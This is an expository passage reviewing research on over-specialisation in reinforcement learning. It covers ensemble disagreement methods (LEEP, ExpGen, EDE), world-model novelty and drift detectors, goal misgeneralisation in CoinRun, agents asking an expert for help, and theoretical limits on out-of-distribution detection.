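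The result assumes that the agent's prior gives some weight to environments close to the true one, and that enough data would distinguish the true environment from the others. Training in the two-door rooms breaks the second assumption because the data fit both worlds. An agent that kept both rules would still expect to learn something from a room with the red door on the right, but it never enters such a room in training. Its bonus would fade in every room it could visit, even though it still couldn't tell which rule was correct.

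Caron and colleagues tested whether the signals fade in a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They added noise to the car's movements, and in one version the noise was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. While the car moved at random, expected information gain fell towards zero in both versions, but prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off at higher values.

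An agent then used its models to plan up to 100 steps ahead, with one of these measures as a bonus. With expected information gain, it reached the top within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs when the noise varied and 17 of 20 when it was constant. With entropy, it did so in 8 and 10 runs, respectively. With constant noise, agents that received the same bonuses but learned only from past steps, without planning, never reached the top in that time.

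These agents explored the environment they were tested in, so their results don't show whether disagreement helps an agent in a new context. Procgen provides some evidence on this.

### Policies trained to agree

Ghosh and colleagues designed LEEP, their method of linked policies, to approximate the ideal agent that takes its own uncertainty into account. It works as follows:

1. For each of four policies, LEEP draws a set of training levels at random. It can draw the same level more than once, so the sets overlap and each leaves some levels out.
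2. Each policy plays its own levels and learns with PPO.
3. During training, each policy also pays a penalty for departing from a combined policy.
4. In a new level, the agent follows the combined policy.

If LEEP draws 200 times with replacement from 200 levels for each policy, each policy trains on about 127 different levels and never sees the other 73 or so. A route that one policy has memorised is unlikely to match what the other policies would do.

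The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescales these so that they add up to 1:

π(a | s) ∝ max_i π_i(a | s)

For example, suppose three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The highest probability given to each action is 0.9, so LEEP's agent chooses each half the time, even though only one policy is more likely to go right. If it averaged the four policies instead, it would go left 70% of the time.

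The loss for policy i, which training reduces, is:

L_i = L_PPO + α·KL(π_i ‖ π)

α is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, combining the policies can fail badly. Suppose going left earns 1 point per step in one possible environment and loses 2 in another, while going right does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing in either. A policy trained in the first environment always goes left, and one trained in the second always goes right. If the two environments are equally likely, going either way loses half a point per step on average, so the agent should wait. But neither policy ever waits, so no mixture of the two will either.

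Ghosh and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty solves this, because policies trained together then reach the best joint policy for the sampled environments. But their experiments don't meet the proof's conditions. For example, with four policies, rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, the proof requires a penalty weight of about 3,500. The experiments used a weight of 1 and a slightly different form of penalty.

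### What LEEP achieved

In the original 2021 tests, LEEP trained on 200 levels and beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, while the two did about equally well in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, LEEP avoided the decline that left PPO worse than its untrained policy.

Variations on the method suggest that the penalty and the way the policies are combined both matter. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies also did worse than taking the highest probability any of them gave each action. Distral, an earlier method with a similar penalty, helped the agent learn the training levels faster but didn't improve its performance on new ones.

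A later comparison by Zisselman and colleagues is less favourable to LEEP. They ran it on all 16 Procgen games, with 25 million training steps and ten runs per game. On new levels, it outscored PPO only in Maze (6.6 against 5.6), Heist (4.5 against 2.4) and BigFish (4.9 against 2.9). In Dodgeball it scored 1.9 against PPO's 2.2, contrary to the original result.

Some of LEEP's low scores reflect poor learning rather than poor generalisation. In Miner, it scored 1.1 on new levels, where PPO scored 7.8, but it also scored only 1.9 on its training levels, where PPO scored 11.3. The penalty may slow learning, or each policy may get too little practice. In games like this, LEEP's low scores on new levels are weak evidence about whether disagreement is a useful signal.

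### Exploring when the policies disagree

LEEP's agent chooses at random when its policies disagree. This is an inefficient way to explore a maze, because an agent that picks a new direction at every step spends much of its time going back and forth. In ExpGen (Explore to Generalize), Zisselman and colleagues instead have the agent follow a policy trained to explore.

The exploring policy tries to visit every state equally often. Its reward at each step depends on how different the current situation is from earlier ones in the same episode:

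r = log(distance from the current image to a similar earlier one)

To save computation, the method shrinks each 64-by-64 image to 21 by 21 before measuring the distance. The policy has a memory, so it can avoid places it has already visited. In Maze, the policy learned to visit every square it could reach except the one with the cheese, because reaching the cheese ends the episode and cuts off further reward.

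This policy transferred well to new levels. The generalisation gaps after training on 200 levels, given as percentages, were:

| Game | Gap for the exploring policy | Gap for a reward-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because each policy has its own kind of score and the logarithm of a distance has no natural zero. But the exploring policy's training scores came close to those of a hand-designed explorer, which in Maze follows one wall, so the policy wasn't equally bad everywhere.

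Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorise than reward-seeking. A reward-seeking policy can learn where the cheese is in each training maze. Knowing this only helps an exploring policy avoid the cheese, so training pushes it more towards learning how to move through mazes in general. They leave open whether the exploring policy also copes better with changes in how the environment works.

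ExpGen combines this policy with ten reward-seeking policies, which train with an ordinary algorithm and no penalty for disagreeing. In a new level, the rule is:

- If at least k of the ten policies choose the same action, the agent takes it.
- Otherwise the agent follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps, usually only a few, and then checks again.

The designer chooses the threshold k. The number of exploring steps is random because the agent could otherwise get stuck in a loop where the exploring policy moves it one square to the right and the reward-seeking policies agree on moving it back.

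### Where exploring helps

With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best. In Heist it scored 7.4, compared with 4.5 for LEEP and 2.4 for PPO. Both results were the best on their games when Zisselman and colleagues published them in 2023. In their table, LEEP scores slightly higher than ExpGen in Leaper, with 4.4 against 4.0, although they write that ExpGen substantially outperforms LEEP on all games.

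The ten policies were trained with PPO, the same algorithm as the agent that scored 5.6 in Maze, barely more than an agent that can't see the maze. ExpGen's large improvement, to 8.3, therefore comes from changing when the agent follows them. The exploring policy avoids the cheese, so the agent also needs the ten policies to reach it. Zisselman and colleagues also trained a single policy on a weighted sum of the two rewards. At its best, it scored higher than PPO in Maze but lower than ExpGen.

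Maze suits this method unusually well. The cheese is worth the same however long the agent takes, provided it gets there before the episode ends, so wandering loses the agent little reward and is a good fallback. Exploring is less useful where the difficulty is visual. In BigFish, ExpGen scored 6.0, while IDAAC, a method that discourages the agent from relying on irrelevant features, scored 18.5. Training ExpGen's ten policies with IDAAC also gave 18.5, so the switching added nothing in that game.

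In Dodgeball, ExpGen scored 2.9 on new levels with PPO policies and 2.8 with IDAAC policies, despite training scores of 5.8 and 5.3. The best other method scored only 4.2. Zisselman and colleagues don't know whether a different combination of methods would help or whether the game needs another approach.

Exploration can also be dangerous. A robot that is uncertain whether to cross a road shouldn't move around at random until its uncertainty falls. Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding an ensemble that estimates how good each action is, so that the agent can rule out actions the ensemble's members agree are bad. Another option is to hand control to an expert.

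### When every model makes the same mistake

All these methods fail if the models share an error, as when every model in the two-door rooms follows colour. The amount of agreement does not distinguish a shared error from a correct consensus.

Models can share errors even if they are trained independently. Suppose colour is easier for a network to learn than position, so that 90% of training runs produce the colour rule. An ensemble of five then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing no model that follows position. The agent would need 29 models to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If 99% of runs produced the colour rule, it would need 299.

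In practice, the members of an ensemble are rarely independent. To save computation, Jiang and colleagues' agent uses one network to extract features from the image and passes them to an ensemble of several small output networks, called heads. If the shared network discards the position of the doors, no head can recover it.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested an agent with five heads that estimate returns, using two small grid worlds, one with randomly moving butterflies to catch and one with a maze. The heads agreed so closely that the variance between them, about 10⁻⁷ in one world and 10⁻⁸ in the other, was too small to guide exploration. Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute this agreement to the heads learning from shared targets, which makes them converge.

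Those numbers partly reflect how the researchers measured disagreement. Before taking the variance, their method multiplies the heads' estimates by weights, and in the butterfly world the absolute values of these weights summed to about 0.03. This shrinks a difference between heads to at most about 3% of its original size, and the squared difference to about a thousandth. Some of the agreement may also have been justified, because the agents had at least 200,000 steps to learn a 10-by-10 grid. The experiment shows that a disagreement signal can disappear in practice, but not how often heads agree and are wrong in a new environment.

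The agent falls back on counting how often it has taken each action in each situation. Its exploration bonus is proportional to

tanh²(1 / √(N + 1))

where N is the count. The expression is 0.58 for something the agent has never tried and 0.01 after 99 tries. A count can't vanish because networks have converged, but it shows only where the agent has been. An agent could count 10,000 visits to rooms with the red door on the left without learning whether colour or position matters.

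The agent did slightly better with five heads than with one, catching 3.47 butterflies per episode instead of 3.29. The heads barely disagreed, so disagreement is unlikely to explain the gain. The extra heads may have improved the agent's estimate of how random each action's results were, an estimate it uses to avoid noise. An improvement from adding models to an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that their disagreement is informative.

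### Making the models differ

One remedy is to train the models on different contexts, as LEEP does. This can help if a few training contexts break the misleading rule. Suppose that in one of 200 rooms the red door is on the right. If four models each draw 200 rooms at random with replacement, there is an 82% chance that at least one model trains on the exceptional room and at least one doesn't. The models may then disagree about similar rooms, if one exception is enough to change what a network learns. If no training room breaks the rule, every subset fits the rule equally well.

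Splitting the data also leaves each model with less of it. Jiang and colleagues did not split the data for their value heads, relying instead on different starting weights and random batches. They cite earlier work in which such ensembles usually estimated the uncertainty of values better than ensembles trained on separate subsets. That work compared ways of estimating uncertainty in general, so splitting the data may still be better for exposing a shortcut.

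LEEP's penalty can remove the disagreement that a monitor relies on. The penalty discourages a policy from using tricks that work only in its own levels, which helps against memorising. But it does not discourage a rule that holds in every level, because all the policies can follow it together. If one policy did learn to go by position, the penalty would push it towards the others wherever their choices differed.

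A designer could instead train the models to differ, for example by giving each one its own fixed random component so that they start with different predictions in unfamiliar situations. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that this doesn't by itself stop value heads from converging when they share training targets.

Another way is to reward the models for making different predictions about extra situations while still fitting the training data. If the extra situations are pictures of rooms with the red door on the right, this could produce one model that predicts from colour and another that predicts from position, even if nobody tells the agent which door opens. But either the designer has to supply those pictures or the agent has to generate them. The models could also earn the reward by disagreeing about something trivial, such as whether doors open in rooms with green wallpaper, which would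 make the agent uncertain in every such room.

If the models share a mistake, agreement can also stop the agent from recovering. ExpGen's reward-seeking policies have no memory. Suppose all ten choose the red door and the agent finds it locked. The room looks the same, so the policies will probably choose the red door again, and the agent won't explore because it detects no disagreement. To notice the problem, it would have to compare what the models predicted with what happened when it tried the handle.

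## Surprise after deployment and asking for help

An agent that finds the red door locked has learned something that its training rooms could never have shown it. If it has a world model, it can compare what it predicted with what happened at every step:

1. It predicts what it will observe after its next action.
2. It acts, and measures how far the prediction is from what it then observes.
3. If the error is larger than it usually was in training, the agent raises an alarm.

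The two-worlds argument no longer applies after deployment, because the agent has evidence from the new environment, though it often gets that evidence by making a mistake.

### False alarms, misses and delays

A monitor gives a false alarm when it goes off although nothing has changed, and it misses a change when it never goes off in response. The detection delay is the number of steps between the first observable sign of a change and the alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and shortens delays but causes more false alarms.

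False alarms add up because the agent checks at every step. If ordinary errors exceed the threshold on 1% of steps, independently, the monitor will go off at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes. Waiting for three large errors in a row reduces this to about one episode in 10,000, but delays every alarm by at least two steps. In practice, large errors tend to come in runs, so the improvement is smaller.

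### Comparing imagined and observed states

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) built an alarm that doesn't require the designer to choose a threshold. Choosing one takes some idea of how large the coming changes will be, and the researchers wanted to detect changes nobody had anticipated.

Their main version uses DreamerV2, whose world model summarises each situation in a set of internal variables, z. The model can estimate z from its history h together with the latest image x, from either one alone, or from neither. The alarm stays silent as long as:

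KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | neither)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | x)]

The left side is the surprise, which is how much the image changes the model's prediction from its history. The right side is how much closer the model's estimate from the image alone is to its full estimate than an estimate from no information would be. In familiar surroundings, the left side is small because the history predicts the image well, and the right side is large because the image is informative.

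Here is an invented example in which z records only whether a door is open. The percentages are the model's probability that it is open:

| | Door behaves as expected | Door is unexpectedly shut | Door opens at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| From neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| From history alone | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| From the image alone | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| From both | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Left side | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.64 |
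| Right side | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes | Yes |

The random door sets off the alarm even though nothing about it has changed. Whenever the history doesn't help predict z, the left side equals the first term on the right, so the alarm goes off unless the estimate from the image alone exactly matches the full estimate.

This matters less when most of the scene is predictable. If the variables are independent, their divergences add up. A predictable door stays 0.54 below the limit and a random door exceeds it by only 0.07, so one predictable door makes up for seven random ones. A mostly random environment would be a problem.

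### What the alarm detected

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in unaltered environments, then ran them for 300 episodes in each altered version without further learning. The environments were a small maze with a key and a door, four Atari games, and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, which the agent saw as images. The alterations included invisible cars, a missing door and changes in friction.

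The experimenters compared the method with two others, PP-MARE and RIQN. PP-MARE compares the image the world model predicted with the image it reconstructs after receiving the real one. RIQN uses an ensemble of five models and accumulates their prediction errors over time. Both need thresholds, which they tuned for each environment.

The new method's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. PP-MARE's was at most 4%, while RIQN's averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the simulated bodies. The detection delays, in steps, varied a great deal with the kind of change:

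| Change | New method | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | at most 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.87 |
| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| Cart-pole: slight sensor noise | 24.1 | 61.3 | 3.67 |
| Four-legged robot: higher damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

RIQN's false-alarm rate on the cart-pole reached 68%, which makes its short delay there less impressive, because a monitor that goes off most of the time will always seem quick.

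None of the methods could detect the change in the four-legged robot's damping, which affects how quickly its movements die away. The new method gave a step from the altered environment a higher alarm score than an ordinary step 51% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. Perhaps the altered robot looked much the same on camera.

An alarm of this kind detects that something is different, not that the policy will fail. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, it went off as soon as the cars changed colour, although an agent that avoids cars of any colour would have no reason to stop.

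The alarm can also go off at things that were there all along. In a maze with a disabled goal, the experimenters counted only contact with that goal as new, and the alarm was right 49% of the time. It also went off at views of a door that the agent could have seen in training but never had, because it always went through from left to right. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, the accuracy rose to 91%. The extra alarms are a nuisance for someone looking for changes in the world, but they are useful for detecting over-specialisation because they mark places where the agent's experience was too narrow.

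### Slow drift

Sudden changes are easier to detect than gradual ones. When a camera lens fogs up over weeks, for example, each observation differs little from the one before. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested how fast such drift has to be before an agent detects it.

The experiment used four simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Hopper, which had learned to move with PPO. A world model predicted each robot's next sensor readings. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and from step 300 Hong added a growing shift to the velocity readings:

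shift = ε × (steps since the drift began)

Hong tested three families of detector. The first smoothed the squared prediction error and compared it with its normal average, the second tracked how much the error varied, and the third checked whether the error exceeded a high percentile of its normal range. Hong also tried world models of three sizes.

Each detector had a sharp threshold. Below a certain value of ε it almost never went off, and above it, it almost always did. The ranges below are for the detectors based on the smoothed error, and the last column multiplies them by the 700 steps of drift in a full episode:

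| Robot | Normal squared error | Threshold for ε | Shift after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |

A more accurate world model didn't make drift easier to notice. Hopper's model had the smallest errors but the highest detection threshold. Enlarging HalfCheetah's model cut its normal error from 0.254 to 0.145 but barely changed the threshold. Hong attributes this to the detector measuring each error relative to the normal spread of errors, which shrinks as the model improves.

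Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation, but the experiment shows only that the detectors missed it within 700 steps. A drift half as fast would reach the same shift after 1,400 steps, and might set off the alarm then. The threshold therefore depends partly on the length of the episode.

Hopper, which has one leg, shows a different danger, that an agent can fail before a detector reacts. With ε at 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector went off. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. A more sensitive detector might react sooner but would raise more false alarms. Hopper also fell in about half of episodes with almost no drift, so the drift didn't cause all of the falls.

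### Is periodic drift invisible?

The preprint's boldest claim is that no monitor based on prediction error can detect drift that rises and falls in a regular cycle. For this test, the shift was:

shift = ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × steps since the drift began)

The drift triggered no detector on any robot. Hong argues that the positive and negative shifts cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error doesn't show it.

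This explanation doesn't work, because the world model's errors are squared at every step and so can't cancel. Errors of +0.3 and −0.3, for example, both become 0.09. Unlike Hong's detectors, the monitor that Sorg and colleagues gave their simulated bird averages signed errors before squaring them, so it could miss a regular cycle in which positive and negative errors cancel.

The comparison between linear and periodic drift is also unfair, because at the same ε, linear drift grows to 700ε by the end of the episode, while periodic drift never exceeds ε. Hong reports that with ε at 0.01, linear drift in HalfCheetah raised the power of the error signal to 201.6 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. But the linear shift had grown to 7, while the periodic shift was at most 0.01, which even a perfect detector might miss.

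The size of the drift can't explain all the missed detections, though. Hong also reports no detections at ε = 0.5, where the periodic shift swings between −0.5 and 0.5, yet the most sensitive detectors in HalfCheetah picked up linear drift by the time it reached about 0.21. In Walker2d, detectors went off in 12–44% of episodes with hardly any drift, but the detection rate under periodic drift was about zero. Even a monitor that did not respond to drift should have produced its usual false alarms, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs.

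The result needs replicating with periodic and linear drifts of the same size. For now it is weak evidence of any fundamental limit.

### A familiar world and the wrong goal

An agent can also fail when its world model is almost entirely accurate. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents in CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they later moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

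Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall. "Go right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin".

A simple score can hide the problem because the coin often lies on the agent's route. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't correct the mistake, but Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agents' behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

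The prediction error can stay low throughout, because gravity, jumping and monsters all work as before in the altered levels. The coin may raise the error when it first comes into view in an odd place. But if it covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 64-by-64 image, it makes up only 0.6% of what the model has to predict, and after that it stays where it is. The agent then jumps over the coin and lands where the model predicted, and the error calculation doesn't compare this outcome with what the designer wanted.

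In another of their games, the test used the same kinds of objects as training, and they worked the same way. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

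A model that also predicts rewards would have a better chance of detecting the failure. In CoinRun, it should predict 10 points at the end of the level and register a large prediction error when none arrive, but by then the agent has already run past the coin. Such a monitor also needs rewards after deployment, when there may be nobody to supply them.

Surprise could reveal a problem sooner when mistakes are penalised immediately. In a task from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit coloured targets in the right order, with a penalty for each wrong one, and could observe its most recent reward. It learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The test paired it with a partner that used a bad order, so an agent that followed this partner would receive an unexpected penalty at the first wrong target.

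### Asking an expert in CoinRun

An agent that notices it is in trouble can explore, as ExpGen does, or it can ask for help.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun with the moved coin. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 altered levels. Whenever the first agent's signal crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.

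Five of the signals came from the agent's policy. They were the probability of its most likely action, the probability of the action it chose, the raw network scores behind each of these, and the policy's entropy. Two more came from Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, so that unusual inputs land further away. One used the raw image and the other used the agent's internal features.

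All seven signals led to more coins than playing without help. The five policy signals did about equally well. Deep SVDD did clearly better when it used the agent's features, but only slightly better when it used the raw image.

An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than the agents that used policy signals and about as well as those that used Deep SVDD. A signal that can't beat random asking doesn't help the agent choose when to ask.

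The timing of the requests explains much of the result. Agents with policy signals asked mostly at the far wall, after they had run past the coin, and rarely when the coin was in front of them. The agent with Deep SVDD on its internal features asked throughout the level, so some of its requests came early enough, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between the requests and the coin. Random requests also come throughout the level, so an agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once in the ten steps before it reaches the coin.

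To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two decision-makers directly on the altered levels to choose between the agent's action and the expert's. This is impossible in practice but gives a target. Both decision-makers did far better than any of the signals, and better than the expert playing alone.

| What the decision-maker saw | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
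|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

When the decision to ask for help was based on the image, the agent asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. When the decision was based on the agent's features, it asked near ledges, which was a good strategy because many of the coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues similarly found that the coin made no discernible difference to their agent's estimate of its future reward.

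That inference is plausible but slightly too strong. The features may contain some information about the coin that the decision-maker didn't use because asking for help near ledges already worked so well. Either way, a monitor that reads only these features will have difficulty detecting that the coin has moved. Hüyük and colleagues would call this recognition regret, because the encoder left out information needed for the decision.

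### Nineteen environments

CoinRun could be a special case, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and 5 robot-arm tasks. An agent called the novice could hand control to an expert and take it back at any step.

Each step under the expert's control has a price:

reward = task reward − α × (the expert's average reward per step)

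Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If α is 0.5, each request for help deducts 0.05 points, so an agent that always asks keeps about 5 points. If α is 1, it keeps nothing. The researchers scored each method over a range of α values.

No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance, again did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Signals from the novice's action scores, such as the gap between its two most likely actions, did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. In CoinRun, however, Deep SVDD had a slight advantage, so the best signal probably depends on what has changed.

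As before, the researchers trained decision-makers directly on the test environments, and these did substantially better than the ordinary methods in 10 of the 19. In 15 environments, they generally worked better when their input included the raw observation than when it included only the novice's features or action probabilities. A network trained only to do its task doesn't seem to develop a readily usable signal of when it needs help.

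These scores combine the return with the penalty for asking, so they don't show whether the novices asked before or after their mistakes. The clearest evidence on timing comes from the CoinRun experiment.

### Rehearsing the failure

Danesh and colleagues had to choose each threshold without using the expert or the test environment. They did it by rehearsing the situation in training:

1. Train a weaker novice by giving it less training.
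2. Let the weaker novice act in the training environment, where it often fails.
3. Let the real novice, which has mastered that environment, play the expert.
4. Choose the threshold that gives the best results, and use it after deployment.

In 14 of the 19 environments, the best method used the rehearsal. Choosing thresholds on the real test environment instead usually made little difference, though the Procgen games BossFight and CoinRun were notable exceptions.

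However, the designer has to know roughly how badly the novice will do in the new environment to make the weaker novice comparably bad. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't match the two, and say the rehearsal performed poorly in many of them. The reported results are therefore for cases that suit the method.

I also expect it to work less well when the agent has learned the wrong goal. A half-trained agent fails because it is clumsy, and it may well be unsure of its actions when it does. The agent that runs past the coin moves competently, so a threshold that catches hesitation could miss it entirely.

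### Setting a threshold without examples

There are mathematical reasons why no general recipe exists. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that must recognise familiar classes and flag inputs from classes they never saw in training. A detection problem counts as learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as you like to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. The paper proves that under many conditions no such procedure exists.

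For example, suppose a monitor's score is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in the training environment. In one possible future, the scores of unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between 8 and 12, and in another they are all above 20. In both, familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common.

| Threshold | False alarms in either future | Misses if new scores are 8–12 | Misses if new scores are above 20 |
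|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

A threshold of 8 is better in the future where the scores overlap, and 10 is better in the other future. The training scores are the same in both, so collecting more of them can't show which threshold to use.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without the overlap, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a 64-by-64 colour image can take more than 10^29,000 forms. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives a related condition for inputs that don't overlap, which is that the learner must be able to choose almost any conceivable way of dividing them up.

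These theorems set a demanding standard, under which one procedure must cope with every case in a broad class. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, in which the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. Detectors can therefore still be useful, but a designer has to assume something about the changes to come, as Danesh and colleagues do when they rehearse with a weaker novice.

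Without such an assumption, a designer can control false alarms but not misses. If the alarm goes off only for scores above the 99th percentile in training, about 1% of ordinary steps will set it off. In the new environment, it might go off at every step or still at only about 1% of them.

Trinh and colleagues' policy signals did little to make the agent ask for help more often when it was failing. The researchers set thresholds by percentile, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would have led the agent to ask on 20% of training steps. On the altered levels, it still asked on very nearly 20% of steps, even though it was running past the coin.

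## Does wider exploration in training prevent over-specialisation?

An agent that keeps to the first good route it finds may fail in a new context if it starts off that route or gets pushed off it. Similarly, a commuter who always walks the same way from the station to her office may not know the streets behind the building when the line closes and she has to come by bus. The hypothesis is that an agent that stops exploring as soon as it succeeds learns too narrow a model, and that one that keeps exploring will cope better in new contexts.

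### A five-by-five grid

Jiang and colleagues tested this in a 5×5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in the corner at (0, 0), and the goal is four moves away at (4, 0). Reaching the goal earns 2 points and ends the episode, and every other move subtracts 0.04, so the best score is 1.88. In the test, the agent starts at (0, 4), eight moves from the goal, and the best score is 1.72. Episodes stop after 250 steps, so an agent that never reaches the goal scores −10.

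The agent stores its estimate Q(s, a) for each square and action in a table. It has no images to interpret and no neural network, so a poor representation can't be what goes wrong. The experimenters compared two ways of choosing actions during training. The first agent moves at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The second always takes the action with the highest value of

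Q(s, a) + c·√(ln t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that square, and c sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose t is 1,000, c is 1, and in some square the agent has gone right 100 times and up once. If its estimates are 1.0 for right and 0.5 for up, the totals are 1.26 and 3.13, so it goes up. After about a dozen tries, the bonus for going up has shrunk enough for the agent to prefer going right again.

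Both agents mastered the training task. Across 100 runs, the agent with the bonus also reliably learned the best route from the new corner. The random agent did worse, and its results varied a lot between runs.

Training requires good estimates only in the four squares leading to the goal, which the agent visits all the time, but the test requires them much further away. Each update relies on the estimate for the next square, so information about the goal spreads backwards roughly one square per visit and reaches rarely visited squares last. The bonus evens out how often the agent tries each action. In the theory that Jiang and colleagues cite, the experience needed for accurate estimates everywhere is roughly inversely proportional to how often the agent tries its rarest combination of square and action. The grid has 96 such combinations, so an agent that tried them all equally often would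 try each on about 1% of steps. An agent that tried one of them on only 0.01% of steps would need about 100 times as much experience.

The random agent had probably been to the far corner many times, though. Its ε was 0.9, the best of the ten values, and by symmetry an agent moving entirely at random would reach (0, 4) before the goal in about half its episodes. The random agent failed because its estimates there were still poor. Two other algorithms also explored randomly but learned from whole episodes at once, and their test results fell between those of the random agent and the agent with the bonus. So part of the bonus's advantage comes from making up for a slow learning rule.

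### Exploring where an ensemble is uncertain

Counting doesn't work in a video game, because almost every image is new. For such games, Jiang and colleagues built EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), which replaces the count with the epistemic uncertainty of five output heads, using the variance formula given earlier. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + φ·σ(s, a)

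where σ is the square root of that variance and φ is the weight of the bonus. Sixty-four copies of the agent play at once and share what they learn. Each has its own φ, from about 18 down to about 0.5, so some copies go on exploring after others have settled into a routine.

The results date from 2023. EDE trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, and its median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the agent it extends. The average hides very large differences between games:

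| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE scored 13.3 in Dodgeball, far above 4.2, the best score among the methods that Zisselman and colleagues compared. In Maze, however, it did worse than Cobbe and colleagues' policies that couldn't see the maze. EDE outscored PPO on new levels in eight of the 16 games and fell short in the other eight.

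These scores are better evidence that EDE learns some games well than that it avoids over-specialisation. In BigFish, EDE scored six times as high as PPO on new levels, but its generalisation gap was almost the same (5.4, against 5.5 for PPO). EDE's gap was larger than PPO's in seven games, smaller in seven and the same in two. In Heist, it matched PPO on the training levels but did worse on new ones. The comparison gives no sign that EDE generally narrows the gap, though it doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because EDE and PPO also learn in different ways. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration may help simply by improving training, and found that training and test scores rise together in many of the games.

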